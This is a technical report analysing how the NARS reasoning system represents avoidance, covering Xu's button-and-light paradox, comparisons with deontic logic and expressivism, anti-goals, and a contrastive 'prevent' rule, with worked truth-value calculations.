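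Deontic logicians could write this down because e and V are ordinary parts of their language. Lokhorst lists half a dozen suggestions for what e means, including "it is not the case that all hell breaks loose", and remarks that most of them sound more like poetry than logic. He then proves that, once the logic can quantify over all propositions, e is equivalent to "all obligations are fulfilled". Its negation is therefore "some obligation is not fulfilled", which is as broad as the complement of D. This breadth is harmless in a theory of duties, because neglecting any duty is a violation. But an agent can leave a goal unmet for the moment without having done anything it should avoid (own argument).

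Georg Henrik von Wright's *Deontic Logic and the Theory of Conditions* gives a more exact idea of what goes wrong when a designer writes ¬hurt! for avoidance. The essay analyses "ought" and "may" as two kinds of condition for some state I. What ought to be is necessary for I, as when a traveller ought to hurry to arrive on time. What may be, in a strong sense of "may", is sufficient for I, as when the traveller may take the bus to arrive on time, though the subway would do as well.

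NAL defines a goal as G ⇒ D, which has the form of von Wright's strong "may". On the pursuit reading, ¬hurt! therefore means that the absence of hurt is enough for the desired state. The designer meant that the desired state requires the absence of hurt, which is an "ought". Von Wright shows that something can be obligatory without being permitted in this strong sense, because a requirement need not be a guarantee. The negated goal replaces the requirement with a guarantee, so the agent looks for ways to bring about the absence of hurt (own argument).

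Von Wright also warns that a sufficient condition can come about only if everything necessary for the result is in place, so "p is enough" usually leaves other requirements unstated. The belief that pressing leads to no hurt, for example, leaves out the requirement that the light be off.

The comparison is limited because von Wright's implications hold without exception and NAL's do not. In his system, "hurt excludes I" and "I requires the absence of hurt" are the same claim. In NAL, evidence about the first would come from occasions of hurt, and evidence about the second from occasions of the desired state.

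### A missing place in "disapproves"

The same shortage of places for a "not" appears in the philosophical debate about expressivism, the view that moral sentences express attitudes such as disapproval rather than ordinary beliefs. *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation* (Schroeder, 2008) discusses a problem that Nicholas Unwin had raised. "Jon thinks that murdering is wrong" has three places for a "not", but expressivists want to explain it as "Jon disapproves of murdering", which has only two. The last column of the table adds this report's own comparison with NAL, starting from hurt ⇒ D.

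| Where the "not" goes | With "thinks" and "wrong" | With "disapproves" | In NAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the thinking | Jon does not think that murdering is wrong | Jon does not disapprove of murdering | no evidence about hurt ⇒ D |
| On "wrong" | Jon thinks that murdering is not wrong | no such sentence | hurt ⇒ (¬D) |
| On "murdering" | Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong | Jon disapproves of not murdering | (¬hurt) ⇒ D |

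The exclamation mark in hurt! resembles the verb "disapproves". A designer can leave the sentence out of the agent's memory or negate the event inside it, but cannot negate the mark itself. Someone who needs the form in the middle row will be tempted to use one of the others instead, and A3 uses the bottom row.

Schroeder proves that expressivists cannot explain "stealing is not wrong" as disapproval of something else. Suppose it expressed disapproval of some x, and "not stealing is not wrong" expressed disapproval of some y. For each sentence to be inconsistent with the one it denies, x would have to be incompatible with stealing, and y with not stealing. But then x and y would be incompatible with each other, which would make the two "not wrong" sentences inconsistent too. They are consistent, since many acts are neither wrong to do nor wrong to leave undone.

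Most expressivists therefore introduced a separate attitude, tolerance, and declared that nobody can consistently disapprove of an act and tolerate it. Schroeder objects that this leaves the inconsistency unexplained. He proposes splitting disapproval into two parts, a general attitude of *being for* something and the relation of blaming someone for an act. Jon, who thinks murdering is wrong, is for blaming people for it. Someone who thinks it is not wrong is for *not* blaming people for it. The two now have the same attitude towards contradictory things, as do two people with contradictory beliefs, and the "not" fits between the attitude and the blaming. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* agrees that the expressivist needs more structure, but argues for putting it into a quantifier, a word like "all" or "some".

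Desire in NAL already has the structure that Schroeder recommends, but the notation hides it by shortening G ⇒ D to G!. The full form shows that wanting hurt conflicts with being averse to it because the same occasions that count for hurt ⇒ D count against hurt ⇒ ¬D.

The two cases are parallel only in form. In Jon's case the middle row is weak, because it only lifts a condemnation. In NAL the middle row is as strong as the desire it denies, because negation there swaps the evidence for and against. Schroeder's proof also doesn't transfer to avoidance. Someone can tolerate both an act and its omission without difficulty, but an agent averse to both an event and its absence already has a problem (own argument).

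### Taking the negation out

Deontic logic and the debate about expressivism both support Xu's claim that pursuing an absence differs from being averse to a presence. But neither explains how an agent picks its means, so they leave open whether confusing the two makes the agent press.

To find out, give the agent a sensor that reports the event *safe* on every occasion when nothing hurts. *Safe* covers exactly the occasions that ¬hurt covered, but it is a positive event like *food*. The derivation becomes (own calculation):

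↑press ⇒ safe ⟨0.9; 0.99⟩ and safe! ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩ give ↑press! ⟨0.9; 0.88⟩

The desire to press is as strong as before. When the light comes on, the belief (light, ↑press) ⇒ safe ⟨0.3; 0.99⟩ provides the same weak evidence against pressing, ⟨0.3; 0.09⟩, and the agent presses again, even though no premise contains a negation. The renamed example would be easier to build, since the agent no longer has to expect hurt and have that expectation fail before it can register that hurt is absent.

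Xu has a good reply. He distinguishes pursuing from avoiding, and a designer who writes safe! has chosen pursuit, whatever the goal is called. He accepts pursuing an absence as legitimate when the system's goal really is to realize that absence. On his account, the agent in the renamed example does what it has been told.

But suppose the designer does want the agent to pursue safety. The agent is safe only nine times in ten if it presses the button, and always safe if it leaves it alone. Pressing is a poor way to pursue safety, so the pursuit reading alone doesn't justify it.

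The same problem arises when the goal is food, which is clearly something to pursue, so the designer has not confused a desire with an aversion. Suppose food drops into the agent's tray on every occasion without a press, but a press jams the hopper one time in ten. The agent learns ↑press ⇒ food ⟨0.9; 0.99⟩. Given the goal food! ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩, it derives ↑press! ⟨0.9; 0.88⟩ and presses. Over 700 occasions, it loses about 70 meals it would have had by doing nothing (own calculation).

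### Comparing pressing with waiting

What the agent lacks in all of these examples is a comparison. A simple measure of what an action contributes is ΔP, the difference between the probability of the result with the action and its probability without it:

ΔP = P(¬hurt | press) − P(¬hurt | wait)

A positive value means that the result is more common after pressing, a negative value that it is less common. The history of 700 presses, together with the assumption that waiting has never hurt, gives these values (own calculation):

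| | Unhurt after pressing | Unhurt after waiting | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| Light off | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Overall | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

The agent's belief ↑press ⇒ ¬hurt contains only the 0.9, which on its own looks like a strong reason to press. But the value for waiting is 1.0, so comparing the two slightly favors not pressing.

The agent can keep the negated goal if it compares pressing with waiting. Suppose it also believes ¬↑press ⇒ ¬hurt ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩. From the goal ¬hurt!, pressing then gets an expectation of 0.85 and waiting gets 0.99 (own calculation). The agent therefore waits, whether the light is on or off, even though it still uses the notation that Xu identifies as the cause of the paradox.

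An ordinary NARS does not have the extra belief. The counts that Hammer defines leave out every occasion when the agent did not act, and Xu notes that a NARS cannot simply observe events that have not occurred. Wang and Hammer's comparison between pursuing a candidate and not pursuing it does not supply the belief either, because a high desire-value for pressing does not show what would have happened if the agent had waited. Xu requires contrastive evidence before the agent may believe that an action *prevents* something, but not for ordinary goals, so the agent with the jammed hopper would go on pressing.

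Requiring that a means serve an end that could fail is not enough to avoid the paradox. Von Wright's revised definition of a sufficient condition includes this requirement, since p is sufficient for q only if q can be absent. If nothing could ever hurt the agent, pressing would no longer count as a way to stay unhurt. But the agent in the example can be hurt, because it sometimes presses under the light, so the definition does not rule out pressing. The agent needs to know whether the end fails more often without the action, and the definition only tests whether the end could fail at all.

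This comparison is also reliable only if the agent presses and waits in similar circumstances. During motor babbling it does, because it presses at random. Once its goals determine when it presses, the circumstances may differ. An agent that pressed only when danger was near would find hurt more common after pressing, even if pressing protected it.

### The neglected warning about the light

The agent also lets its general belief about pressing override its warning about the light, however it settles the conflict between them.

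This is a separate fault, as a repair shows. Let the agent ignore the general belief whenever the light is on, and change nothing else. The only remaining value for pressing is then ⟨0.3; 0.09⟩. Its expectation is 0.48, just below the threshold of 0.5, and the agent holds still. With the light off it goes back to pressing for no benefit. The table compares the repairs, using F_ded and a threshold of 0.5 (own calculation):

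| Agent | Light off | Light on |
|---|---|---|
| Goal ¬hurt!, no repair | presses | presses |
| Goal safe! in place of ¬hurt! | presses | presses |
| Goal ¬hurt!, uses only the specific belief when the light is on | presses | waits |
| Goal ¬hurt!, compares pressing with waiting | waits | waits |

The comparison in the bottom row makes the specific belief unnecessary only in a world as simple as this one. If waiting in the dark hurt the agent half the time, with everything else as before, pressing in the dark would be useful. An agent that waited in the same mix of light and dark as it pressed would stay unhurt on 57% of its waits, so the overall ΔP for pressing would be 0.9 − 0.57, or about +0.33. Under the light, it would still be −0.7 (own calculation). An agent that made only the overall comparison would therefore press under the light and get hurt.

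Even with the specific belief, the agent still needs the comparison. Suppose pressing under the light hurts only 40% of the time. The specific belief then has a frequency of 0.6 for ¬hurt, the expectation of pressing is about 0.53, and the agent presses, although waiting would have been perfectly safe (own calculation). The agent needs to compare pressing with waiting *in the present circumstances*, because a comparison or a specific belief can fail on its own.

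### What the misplaced negation explains

The notation still contributes substantially to the paradox (own argument). It explains why the designer is surprised. The designer meant "avoid hurt" to give the agent reasons against certain actions, but ¬hurt! also gives it reasons *for* actions. An agent with only an aversion to hurt could not have derived "press" directly from "pressing usually leads to no hurt". In Xu's example, replacing pursuit with aversion is also the simpler repair, because the agent needs no record of what happens when it waits.

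The negation also explains why the missing comparison is so damaging in avoidance. Suppose that whistling has no effect on anything, and that food and hurt each turn up by chance on 5% of occasions. Food follows whistling 5% of the time, so an agent that wants food gives whistling an expectation of 0.48 and does not whistle. No hurt follows whistling 95% of the time, so an agent with the goal ¬hurt! gives it an expectation of 0.92 and starts whistling (own calculation). The threshold rejects useless means to a rare event but accepts nearly all useless means to a common one. Agents mostly have to avoid rare things, and the absence of a rare thing is very common.

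The misplaced-negation diagnosis does not cover an agent that rightly pursues a common event. Xu allows such an agent to adopt any action that the event usually follows, and calls the inference appropriate. The examples of *safe* and the jammed hopper suggest that this is too permissive, because backward inference from a sufficient condition can lead the agent to a harmful action even when the goal is what the designer intended. Moving the "not" also does not tell the agent which of its beliefs fits the present situation. Misplaced negation creates the kind of goal on which the fault appears most often, but the fault is in how the agent gets from a goal to a means.

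### Goal alienation

A means that defeats its own end may sound like "goal alienation", which NARS researchers had already described. *The self-organization of goals* uses this term for cases where a goal B was derived from a goal A, but the logical connection between them has become only historical, so achieving B may do little for A or even prevent it.

The process begins when B becomes independent of A. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this functional autonomy in 1937. A system with limited resources cannot keep track of every derivation, and often it shouldn't, since B may serve other goals after the system has achieved or dropped A. Most of the human examples are benign. People now play games and make music for their own sake, whatever their original purpose. The same section argues that alienation is unavoidable in any truly intelligent system, and that controlling such a system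 means attending to its experience as well as its original goals.

The light-and-button paradox can arise without any of this history (own argument). The goal ↑press! is already a bad means when the agent derives it from ¬hurt!, while ¬hurt! is still active. Discarding ↑press! after every cycle and deriving it again from ¬hurt! would be a reasonable remedy for alienation, but here the agent would press just as often, because the derivation itself is the problem.

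The two also differ in what the agent knows. *The self-organization of goals* attributes harmful cases to insufficient knowledge. The system believes that B is a proper step towards A, and learns that B makes A impossible only after achieving B. The agent with the button already knows that pressing under the light usually hurts.

Both faults could occur in one agent. Suppose it derives ↑press! while the light is off, stores the goal, and carries it out only after the light has come on. The agent has kept the goal beyond the circumstances in which it was harmless, which is a small case of alienation. Rechecking the goal before acting would be sensible, but an agent using the same rule would find ↑press! well supported and press anyway.

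## Anti-goals: giving avoidance its own representation

Xu's repair keeps the rules for ordinary goals and adds a second kind of sentence for events the agent is averse to. An agent that should avoid hurt is given the anti-goal hurt¡ (with an inverted exclamation mark) instead of the goal ¬hurt!. To define the new mark, Xu first has to define the negation of the desired state D.

### The opposite of the desired state

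Wang starts from the idealized logic behind NAL, in which every statement is either true or false. For that logic, he defines the sufficient conditions of a statement as all the statements that imply it. An event G is a goal if it is one of the sufficient conditions of D, and every other event is something to avoid.

NAL proper replaces this sharp division with evidence. Wang notes that "not S" can mean either that S is not the case or that the opposite of S is the case. These meanings coincide in a two-valued logic but differ in NAL, which uses the second. ¬D then means the opposite of the desired state, which is the narrower meaning required.

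The aversion-value of G is the truth-value of G ⇒ ¬D, and G¡ is short for that implication. Because this implication is equivalent in NAL to ¬(G ⇒ D), Xu obtains a theorem that connects the two marks:

G¡ ⟨f; c⟩ is equivalent to G! ⟨1 − f; c⟩

Evidence for an anti-goal is therefore evidence against the goal with the same content, and vice versa. The agent can also use the theorem as an inference rule, called the negation rule, to convert a desire-value into an aversion-value or back by subtracting the frequency from 1.

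### How an anti-goal differs from a negated goal

Where the older negation rule took the cook from burn! ⟨0.0; 0.83⟩ to (¬burn)! ⟨1.0; 0.83⟩, Xu's rule takes her to burn¡ ⟨1.0; 0.83⟩. Her hundred evenings now support four different sentences, in two pairs (own calculation):

| Sentence | In full | Evenings that count | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| burn! | burn ⇒ D | the 5 with a burn | ⟨0.0; 0.83⟩ |
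| burn¡ | burn ⇒ ¬D | the 5 with a burn | ⟨1.0; 0.83⟩ |
| (¬burn)! | ¬burn ⇒ D | the 95 without a burn | ⟨0.63; 0.99⟩ |
| (¬burn)¡ | ¬burn ⇒ ¬D | the 95 without a burn | ⟨0.37; 0.99⟩ |

Each value determines the other value in its pair but implies nothing about the values in the other pair. NAL has two general rules that might have carried evidence between the pairs. Contraposition goes from "if A then C" to "if not C then not A", and Wang lets it pass on only the negative evidence. Conversion goes from "if A then C" to "if C then A" and passes on only the positive evidence. Getting from burn¡ to (¬burn)! takes both rules, and in either order the first leaves no evidence that the second can pass on (own calculation). These rules therefore can't turn the cook's aversion to burns into a desire for unburned hands.

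Earlier published work on NARS also treated aversion and pursuit as one idea, so the convention does not rest on Xu's word alone. Hahm, Xu and Wang (2021), in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, define a "negative goal" as a negated event with a high desire-value. (This Xu is Boyang Xu, who wrote the fighter-plane program.) On their definition, the system tries to make the event as false as possible, which sounds like aversion. But the reason they give is that the event's non-occurrence is sufficient for the desired state, which is pursuit. Their example is a system that is to open a door, where pursuing one state is equivalent to avoiding the other. The goal can be that the door be open or that it be not closed, and they prefer the first only because its syntax is simpler.

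The same paper describes a safeguard that could stop the paradox without new notation. Before looking for means, the system checks whether the goal event is already occurring, and if so it moves on to other work. Wang's specification has a similar check, after which the desire-value of the satisfied goal drops sharply. An agent that knew it was unhurt would then never derive a press from ¬hurt! (own argument). But the agent detects the absence of hurt mainly when it expected hurt and none came. When nothing happens for a while, it may have no current belief about hurt, so the goal stays open. hurt¡ needs no such check, because the anti-goal has no effect until the agent has a belief about something that leads to hurt.

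### The paired rules

Xu gives pursuit and avoidance backward rules of the same shape:

A ⇒ C ⟨f₁; c₁⟩ and C! ⟨f₂; c₂⟩ give A! ⟨F_ded⟩

A ⇒ C ⟨f₁; c₁⟩ and C¡ ⟨f₂; c₂⟩ give A¡ ⟨F_ded⟩

The first is assumption A1. The second is A2, which the negated goal had failed to deliver. Both are strong inferences in Xu's sense.

Xu uses F_ded on the principle that a goal rule takes the formula of the forward rule behind it, which here is deduction. He finds that forward rule by writing each goal as an implication that ends in D. For an anti-goal, ¬D replaces D throughout, so every goal rule directly gives a matching anti-goal rule.

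The principle matters more for compound events. Suppose the agent wants A and C together, and A is already the case. It should then want C. The forward rule that resembles this step combines A and C into a conjunction using the formula F_int. Xu uses F_ded instead, because the step derives C ⇒ D from (A ∧ C) ⇒ D and A, which is again deduction.

The choice of formula matters most when one part of the avoided situation is missing. Suppose the cook is averse to a lit ring with a towel on it, with a value of ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩. If the ring is lit, with a truth-value of ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩, she becomes averse to putting the towel there, with a value of ⟨1.0; 0.81⟩. If the ring is cold, at ⟨0.0; 0.9⟩, F_ded gives ⟨0.0; 0.0⟩, and she has no view about the towel. The formula from earlier practice gives ⟨0.0; 0.81⟩. By the negation rule, that is a desire to put the towel on the ring, with a value of ⟨1.0; 0.81⟩,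 only because the ring is off (own calculation).

### Withholding the press

Xu's second case study applies the rules to passive avoidance. The set-up is the food task with hurt in place of food. During motor babbling the agent learns that pressing under the light is always followed by hurt, and its only motivation is an aversion to hurt:

(light, ↑press) ⇒ hurt ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩ and hurt¡ ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩ give (light, ↑press)¡ ⟨1.0; 0.89⟩

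(light, ↑press)¡ ⟨1.0; 0.89⟩ and light ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩ give ↑press¡ ⟨1.0; 0.8⟩

Each step has the same numbers as in the food case, and only the mark differs. The last line is now an anti-goal rather than a goal, so the agent withholds the press instead of pressing. Expressed as a desire-value, ↑press¡ ⟨1.0; 0.8⟩ is ↑press! ⟨0.0; 0.8⟩, with an expectation of 0.1 (own calculation).

Even without an anti-goal, however, the agent would have kept still, since inaction is its default and nothing else in the example gives it a reason to act. An anti-goal's effect shows only when there is a competing goal. Suppose pressing under the light always brings both food and hurt, and the agent wants the food and is averse to the hurt. It then has ↑press! ⟨1.0; 0.8⟩ from the food and ↑press! ⟨0.0; 0.8⟩ from the hurt. If it merges them, even though both rest on the same observation of the light, the result is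 ⟨0.5; 0.89⟩, and the expectation falls from 0.9 to 0.5. This does not exceed a threshold of 0.5, so the anti-goal prevents a press that would otherwise have happened (own calculation).

The aversion counts against pressing but doesn't forbid it. If pressing hurts 70% of the time and still always brings food, the aversion to pressing comes out as ⟨0.7; 0.39⟩. In units of evidence, it has shrunk from about 4 to 0.65, because F_ded multiplies the frequency into the confidence at both steps. The merged expectation is 0.83, so the agent presses (own calculation). That may be acceptable if the pain is mild, but it isn't what a designer who meant hurt¡ as a prohibition would want.

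### Why a goal of frequency 0 is not enough

By Xu's theorem, hurt¡ ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩ is equivalent to hurt! ⟨0.0; 0.9⟩, a goal whose evidence is all negative. A designer could always write the second form, which raises the question of why NAL needs a new mark for it.

The answer lies in what F_ded does with a zero. Given the goal, the agent derives

(light, ↑press) ⇒ hurt ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩ and hurt! ⟨0.0; 0.9⟩ give (light, ↑press)! ⟨0.0; 0.0⟩

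From a negated goal about hurt and the belief that pressing leads to hurt, the agent concludes nothing about pressing. From the equivalent anti-goal and the same belief, it derives an aversion to pressing with a confidence of 0.89. Deduction passes on positive evidence, so the agent can reason backward from its attitude to hurt only when that attitude is expressed as positive evidence. The anti-goal's inverted mark expresses it that way.

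The zero causes no problem in the earlier formula. The same premises give (light, ↑press)! ⟨0.0; 0.89⟩, a firm reason against pressing, so the agent doesn't need anti-goals. But the earlier formula has a drawback, which becomes clear when we compare four simple beliefs about an action A. The table assumes that the agent is certain or nearly certain of both the belief and its attitude (own calculation).

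| The agent believes that | Conclusion by F_ded | Conclusion by the earlier formula |
|---|---|---|
| A always leads to an event it wants | strong reason for A | strong reason for A |
| A never leads to an event it wants | none | strong reason against A |
| A always leads to an event it is averse to | strong reason against A | strong reason against A |
| A never leads to an event it is averse to | none | strong reason for A |

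The F_ded column assumes that the agent writes its aversions as anti-goals. Without them, the third row would also read "none". The bottom row of the other column shows the paradox most clearly, since an agent that reasons this way has a strong reason to do anything that never hurts. The agent needs both F_ded and anti-goals, because F_ded removes the unwanted conclusions in the second and fourth rows and the anti-goal restores the wanted one in the third.

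### The paradox with an anti-goal

The agent from the paradox behaves differently if it has the same two beliefs but the anti-goal hurt¡ ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩ instead of the goal ¬hurt!. When the light is off, only its general belief applies, ↑press ⇒ ¬hurt ⟨0.9; 0.99⟩. The consequent of this belief is ¬hurt, so it does not connect with the anti-goal, and the agent does nothing.

When the light comes on, the warning applies directly, because it already ends in hurt (own calculation):

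(light, ↑press) ⇒ hurt ⟨0.7; 0.99⟩ and hurt¡ ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩ give (light, ↑press)¡ ⟨0.7; 0.69⟩

(light, ↑press)¡ ⟨0.7; 0.69⟩ and light ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩ give ↑press¡ ⟨0.7; 0.48⟩

The desire-value is ⟨0.3; 0.48⟩, with an expectation of 0.40, so the agent does not press. The negated goal had reduced the same warning to ⟨0.3; 0.09⟩, which represents about one-ninth as much evidence.

A more reliable warning now also strengthens the objection to an action instead of weakening it. If pressing under the light always hurts, the anti-goal yields ↑press¡ ⟨1.0; 0.97⟩, whereas the negated goal yielded no objection (own calculation).

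### A weak desire to press comes back

The solution for the dark depends on the agent's leaving its general belief in the form in which it stands. But in NAL a frequency of 0.9 for ↑press ⇒ ¬hurt is also a frequency of 0.1 for ↑press ⇒ hurt. In that form the belief does join with the anti-goal. Xu does not carry out this test (own calculation):

↑press ⇒ hurt ⟨0.1; 0.99⟩ and hurt¡ ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩ give ↑press¡ ⟨0.1; 0.098⟩

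By the negation rule, this aversion-value is the desire-value ↑press! ⟨0.9; 0.098⟩, with an expectation of 0.54. The agent again has a reason to press in order to avoid hurt. The reason is weak, since F_ded has cut its confidence from 0.88 to 0.098, but its expectation is still above 0.5, so it wrongly favors pressing.

Whether the agent acts on it depends on the decision threshold. With Isaev's threshold of 0.5, the agent would press the button in the dark. Wang's specification requires a threshold above 0.5 but doesn't say how far above, and 0.52 would be too low. Hahm and colleagues call the threshold a personality parameter representing the system's cautiousness. Under Xu's repair, then, only a cautious agent avoids pressing the button for no reason.

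The strength of the spurious reason varies oddly with the danger (own calculation):

| Share of presses that hurt | ↑press¡ | Expectation of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⟨0.0; 0.00⟩ | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | ⟨0.1; 0.10⟩ | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | ⟨0.25; 0.25⟩ | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | ⟨0.4; 0.39⟩ | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | ⟨0.5; 0.49⟩ | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | ⟨0.7; 0.69⟩ | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | ⟨1.0; 0.98⟩ | 0.01 |

The agent has the strongest reason to press a button that hurts one time in four, and no reason to press one that never hurts. As the button gets safer, the frequency of the aversion falls, which favors pressing, but the confidence falls too, and the two effects balance at one time in four. However much evidence there is, a single argument of this kind cannot raise the expectation above 0.5625, so a threshold of 0.6 would block it.

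Several such arguments could still add up. Suppose the agent has four aversions, to hurt, noise, cold and smoke, and pressing leads to each of them one time in ten. If the beliefs rest on distinct inputs, the agent may merge the four results, which raises the expectation of pressing to 0.62 (own calculation). The agent would then press because it has many aversions to things that pressing seldom causes.

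When the light is on, the weak desire and the specific warning both apply. Merging them gives an expectation of 0.43, and choosing the value with the higher confidence gives 0.40, so the agent keeps still either way. A procedure that only looks for the best-supported candidate, as Isaev's loop does, would pick the 0.54 and press even with the light on if the threshold were 0.5 (own calculation).

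Under the earlier formula, the paradox returns in full. The general belief gives ↑press¡ ⟨0.1; 0.98⟩, or ↑press! ⟨0.9; 0.98⟩, and the warning gives ↑press! ⟨0.3; 0.97⟩. The negated goal produced the same two ↑press! values. The table shows the expectation of pressing for each combination, using only the general belief when the light is off and merging both beliefs when it is on (own calculation).

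| Representation and formula | Light off | Light on |
|---|---|---|
| ¬hurt!, earlier formula | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| ¬hurt!, F_ded | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| hurt¡, earlier formula | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| hurt¡, F_ded | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The new representation makes no difference in a system that keeps the old formula and uses NAL's equivalences. Changing only the formula doesn't help either. The numbers fall only when both change, and in the dark they remain slightly too high.

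Xu could reply that a program that stores the two forms of the belief separately would never connect ↑press ⇒ ¬hurt with hurt¡. That protects the agent in practice, but only because the agent fails to draw a conclusion that is valid in its own logic, so a later version with better inference would behave worse.

The problem starts when the agent counts presses that did not hurt (own argument). Each is evidence that pressing does not lead to the undesired state. The negation rule turns it into evidence that pressing leads to the *desired* state, although a painless press has achieved nothing the agent wanted. The agent therefore gains a reason to press from evidence that should only permit pressing. Ordinary goals have a similar effect. If food follows pressing one time in ten, an agent that wants food gets ↑press! ⟨0.1; 0.098⟩, a slight reason against pressing. Nobody would notice this effect,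 because it only keeps a passive agent passive, but with an anti-goal it favors acting.

One remedy is to let aversions lower the desire for an action but never raise it (own proposal). The agent would first merge all its aversion-values for the press, so that reassuring evidence could still weaken a warning. It would pass the result on to the desire-value only if the merged frequency exceeded one half. In the dark the merged frequency is 0.1, so the agent doesn't pass it on and has no reason to press at any threshold. Under the light it is 0.64, so the aversion still counts against pressing. The drawback is that G¡ and G! would no longer be fully interchangeable. Xu's theorem would still describe how the two values relate, but the agent could no longer use it freely as a rule of inference.

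In Xu's system, an anti-goal can give rise to a goal through an operation for preventing events, which requires evidence about what happens when the agent does not act. The negation rule provides another way to get from an anti-goal to a goal, without requiring that evidence.

### Events that are neither wanted nor avoided

The idealized division between goals and everything else, if taken literally, would make the agent averse to whistling, the color of the walls, and almost anything else it came across.

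Xu answers that the division is a reference point for defining the two marks, not a claim about real systems. An event about which a NARS has no relevant evidence stays "motivationally unknown", with a confidence of 0 for both its desire-value and its aversion-value. The agent can later acquire an attitude through its bodily make-up, an instruction or inference, and revise it with experience. Xu leaves the details of how it acquires attitudes to future work, and in his examples hurt¡ is given as an input.

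This is a good answer for events that are new to the agent, but it is less clear how to treat a familiar event that makes no difference (own argument). Suppose the agent has whistled a thousand times, and nothing it wants or fears has come of it. The broad reading of ¬D, which made the cook averse to reading her newspaper, still makes the agent firmly averse to whistling.

The narrower reading of ¬D avoids this by treating the thousand whistles as no evidence in either direction. The confidence then stays at 0, so the agent cannot distinguish having found whistling unimportant from never having tried it. This hardly matters for a system that acts only when it has a reason, because it does nothing in both cases.

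## When avoiding something requires action

The anti-goal hurt¡ can stop an agent from pressing a button, but it cannot make the agent press one. This is enough when acting would cause the harm. But when a flame moves towards the cook's sleeve, the cook has to move to avoid being burned, and an agent of this kind stands still by default.

The rules for anti-goals do register the danger. Suppose hurt follows the light unless the agent presses the button, and the agent knows what happens when it waits (own calculation):

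(light, ¬↑press) ⇒ hurt ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩ and hurt¡ ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩ give (light, ¬↑press)¡ ⟨1.0; 0.89⟩

When the light is on, the agent derives (¬↑press)¡ ⟨1.0; 0.8⟩, an aversion to not pressing. But an aversion counts only against its own event, and evidence about not pressing isn't used as evidence about pressing. In the same way, the cook's five evenings with a burn gave her no desire for an unburned hand. The agent therefore waits despite its aversion to waiting, because it has no reason to press.

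### Prevention as a goal

Xu closes this gap with ↑prevent, which he calls a mental operation. Unlike ↑press, it moves no part of a body. It applies to an event, and two equivalences connect it with the marks for goals and anti-goals:

↑prevent(G)! is equivalent to G¡

↑prevent(G)¡ is equivalent to G!

A cook who is averse to burns wants to prevent them, so her aversion burn¡ ⟨1.0; 0.83⟩ becomes the goal ↑prevent(burn)! ⟨1.0; 0.83⟩. Likewise, a cook who wants soup is averse to preventing it. The numbers stay the same in both conversions.

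The older negation rule gave the same value to (¬burn)!, the kind of goal that caused the paradox. The new goal is safer only because fewer beliefs lead to it (own argument). "Pressing usually leads to no hurt" ends in ¬hurt, so it connects with ¬hurt! but not with ↑prevent(hurt)!. To act on the new goal, the agent needs a belief that ends in ↑prevent(hurt), which is harder to get.

### The contrastive rule

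The agent obtains it from a rule that compares acting with not acting. For any condition C, action A and result R:

if (C ∧ A) ⇒ ¬R and (C ∧ ¬A) ⇒ R, then (C ∧ A) ⇒ ↑prevent(R)

Xu gives the example of a fan. When the temperature is high, turning on the fan leads to no overheating and leaving it off leads to overheating, so the agent may believe that turning on the fan *prevents* overheating in those conditions. On a cool day, nothing overheats whether the fan is on or off, so turning it on does not count as preventing overheating.

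The rule compares pressing with waiting, much as ΔP does, and it does so within a single condition. The agent in the paradox lacked both. Waiting never hurt that agent, whether the light was on or off, so under the rule it cannot conclude that pressing prevents hurt, however often it has pressed and not been hurt.

Xu stores this as a belief with the truth-value ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩ and attaches it to ↑prevent, where certain conditions trigger it. Adding it as a new rule of inference instead would have effects throughout the system.

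### How large the contrast has to be

In Xu's examples the fan and the button always work, and the harm always comes without them. Real remedies are less tidy. Let *a* be the share of presses that hurt does not follow, and *b* the share of waits that hurt does follow. If the agent multiplies the frequencies of the two halves, the usual treatment of "and" in NAL, then "pressing prevents hurt" has the frequency ab, while ΔP is a + b − 1 (own calculation):

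| Situation | No hurt after acting (a) | Hurt after waiting (b) | ΔP | Frequency of "acting prevents hurt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sure remedy for a certain harm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A good remedy for a likely harm | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Whistling, with hurt on 5% of occasions | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| The paradox's button under the light | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| A sure remedy for a harm that comes one time in ten | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

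An action that makes no difference has b = 1 − a, so its frequency is a(1 − a), which never exceeds ¼. If the frequency is above ½, then a + b is above 1.41, so hurt is at least 41 percentage points more common after waiting than after acting. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent therefore acts only when hurt is much more common after waiting, and it no longer whistles superstitiously.

The bottom row shows the rule's drawback. A pan handle sticks out over the edge of the stove, and on one evening in ten somebody knocks it. Turning the handle inward removes the danger and has no downside, but the agent gives "turning the handle prevents a burn" a frequency of 0.1 and leaves the handle where it is. A stronger aversion to burns would not help, because the frequency of an aversion-value cannot exceed 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. The rule therefore suits harms that are more likely than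 not, but many sensible precautions guard against less likely ones (own argument).

Xu also leaves open how the agent picks the condition C. Suppose waiting in the dark always hurts, and the rest of the paradox's history stays the same. Pressing is now necessary to avoid hurt in the dark but still harmful under the light. If C is the light or its absence, the rule is correct in both cases. But C could also be "the button is in view", which is true in both cases. An agent that waited in the same mix of light and dark would find no hurt after 90% of its presses and hurt after 86% of its waits. It would conclude with a frequency of 0.77 that pressing prevents hurt. Merging this with the warning about the light gives pressing an expectation of 0.51 under the light, just enough to pass a threshold of 0.5 (own calculation).

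### Pressing to stop hurt

In Xu's third case study, hurt follows the light unless the agent presses the button. The agent's only motivation is hurt¡, and it starts without either of the beliefs that the contrastive rule requires.

It first learns that the light leads to hurt after an interval:

(light, ) ⇒ hurt ⟨1.0; 0.67⟩

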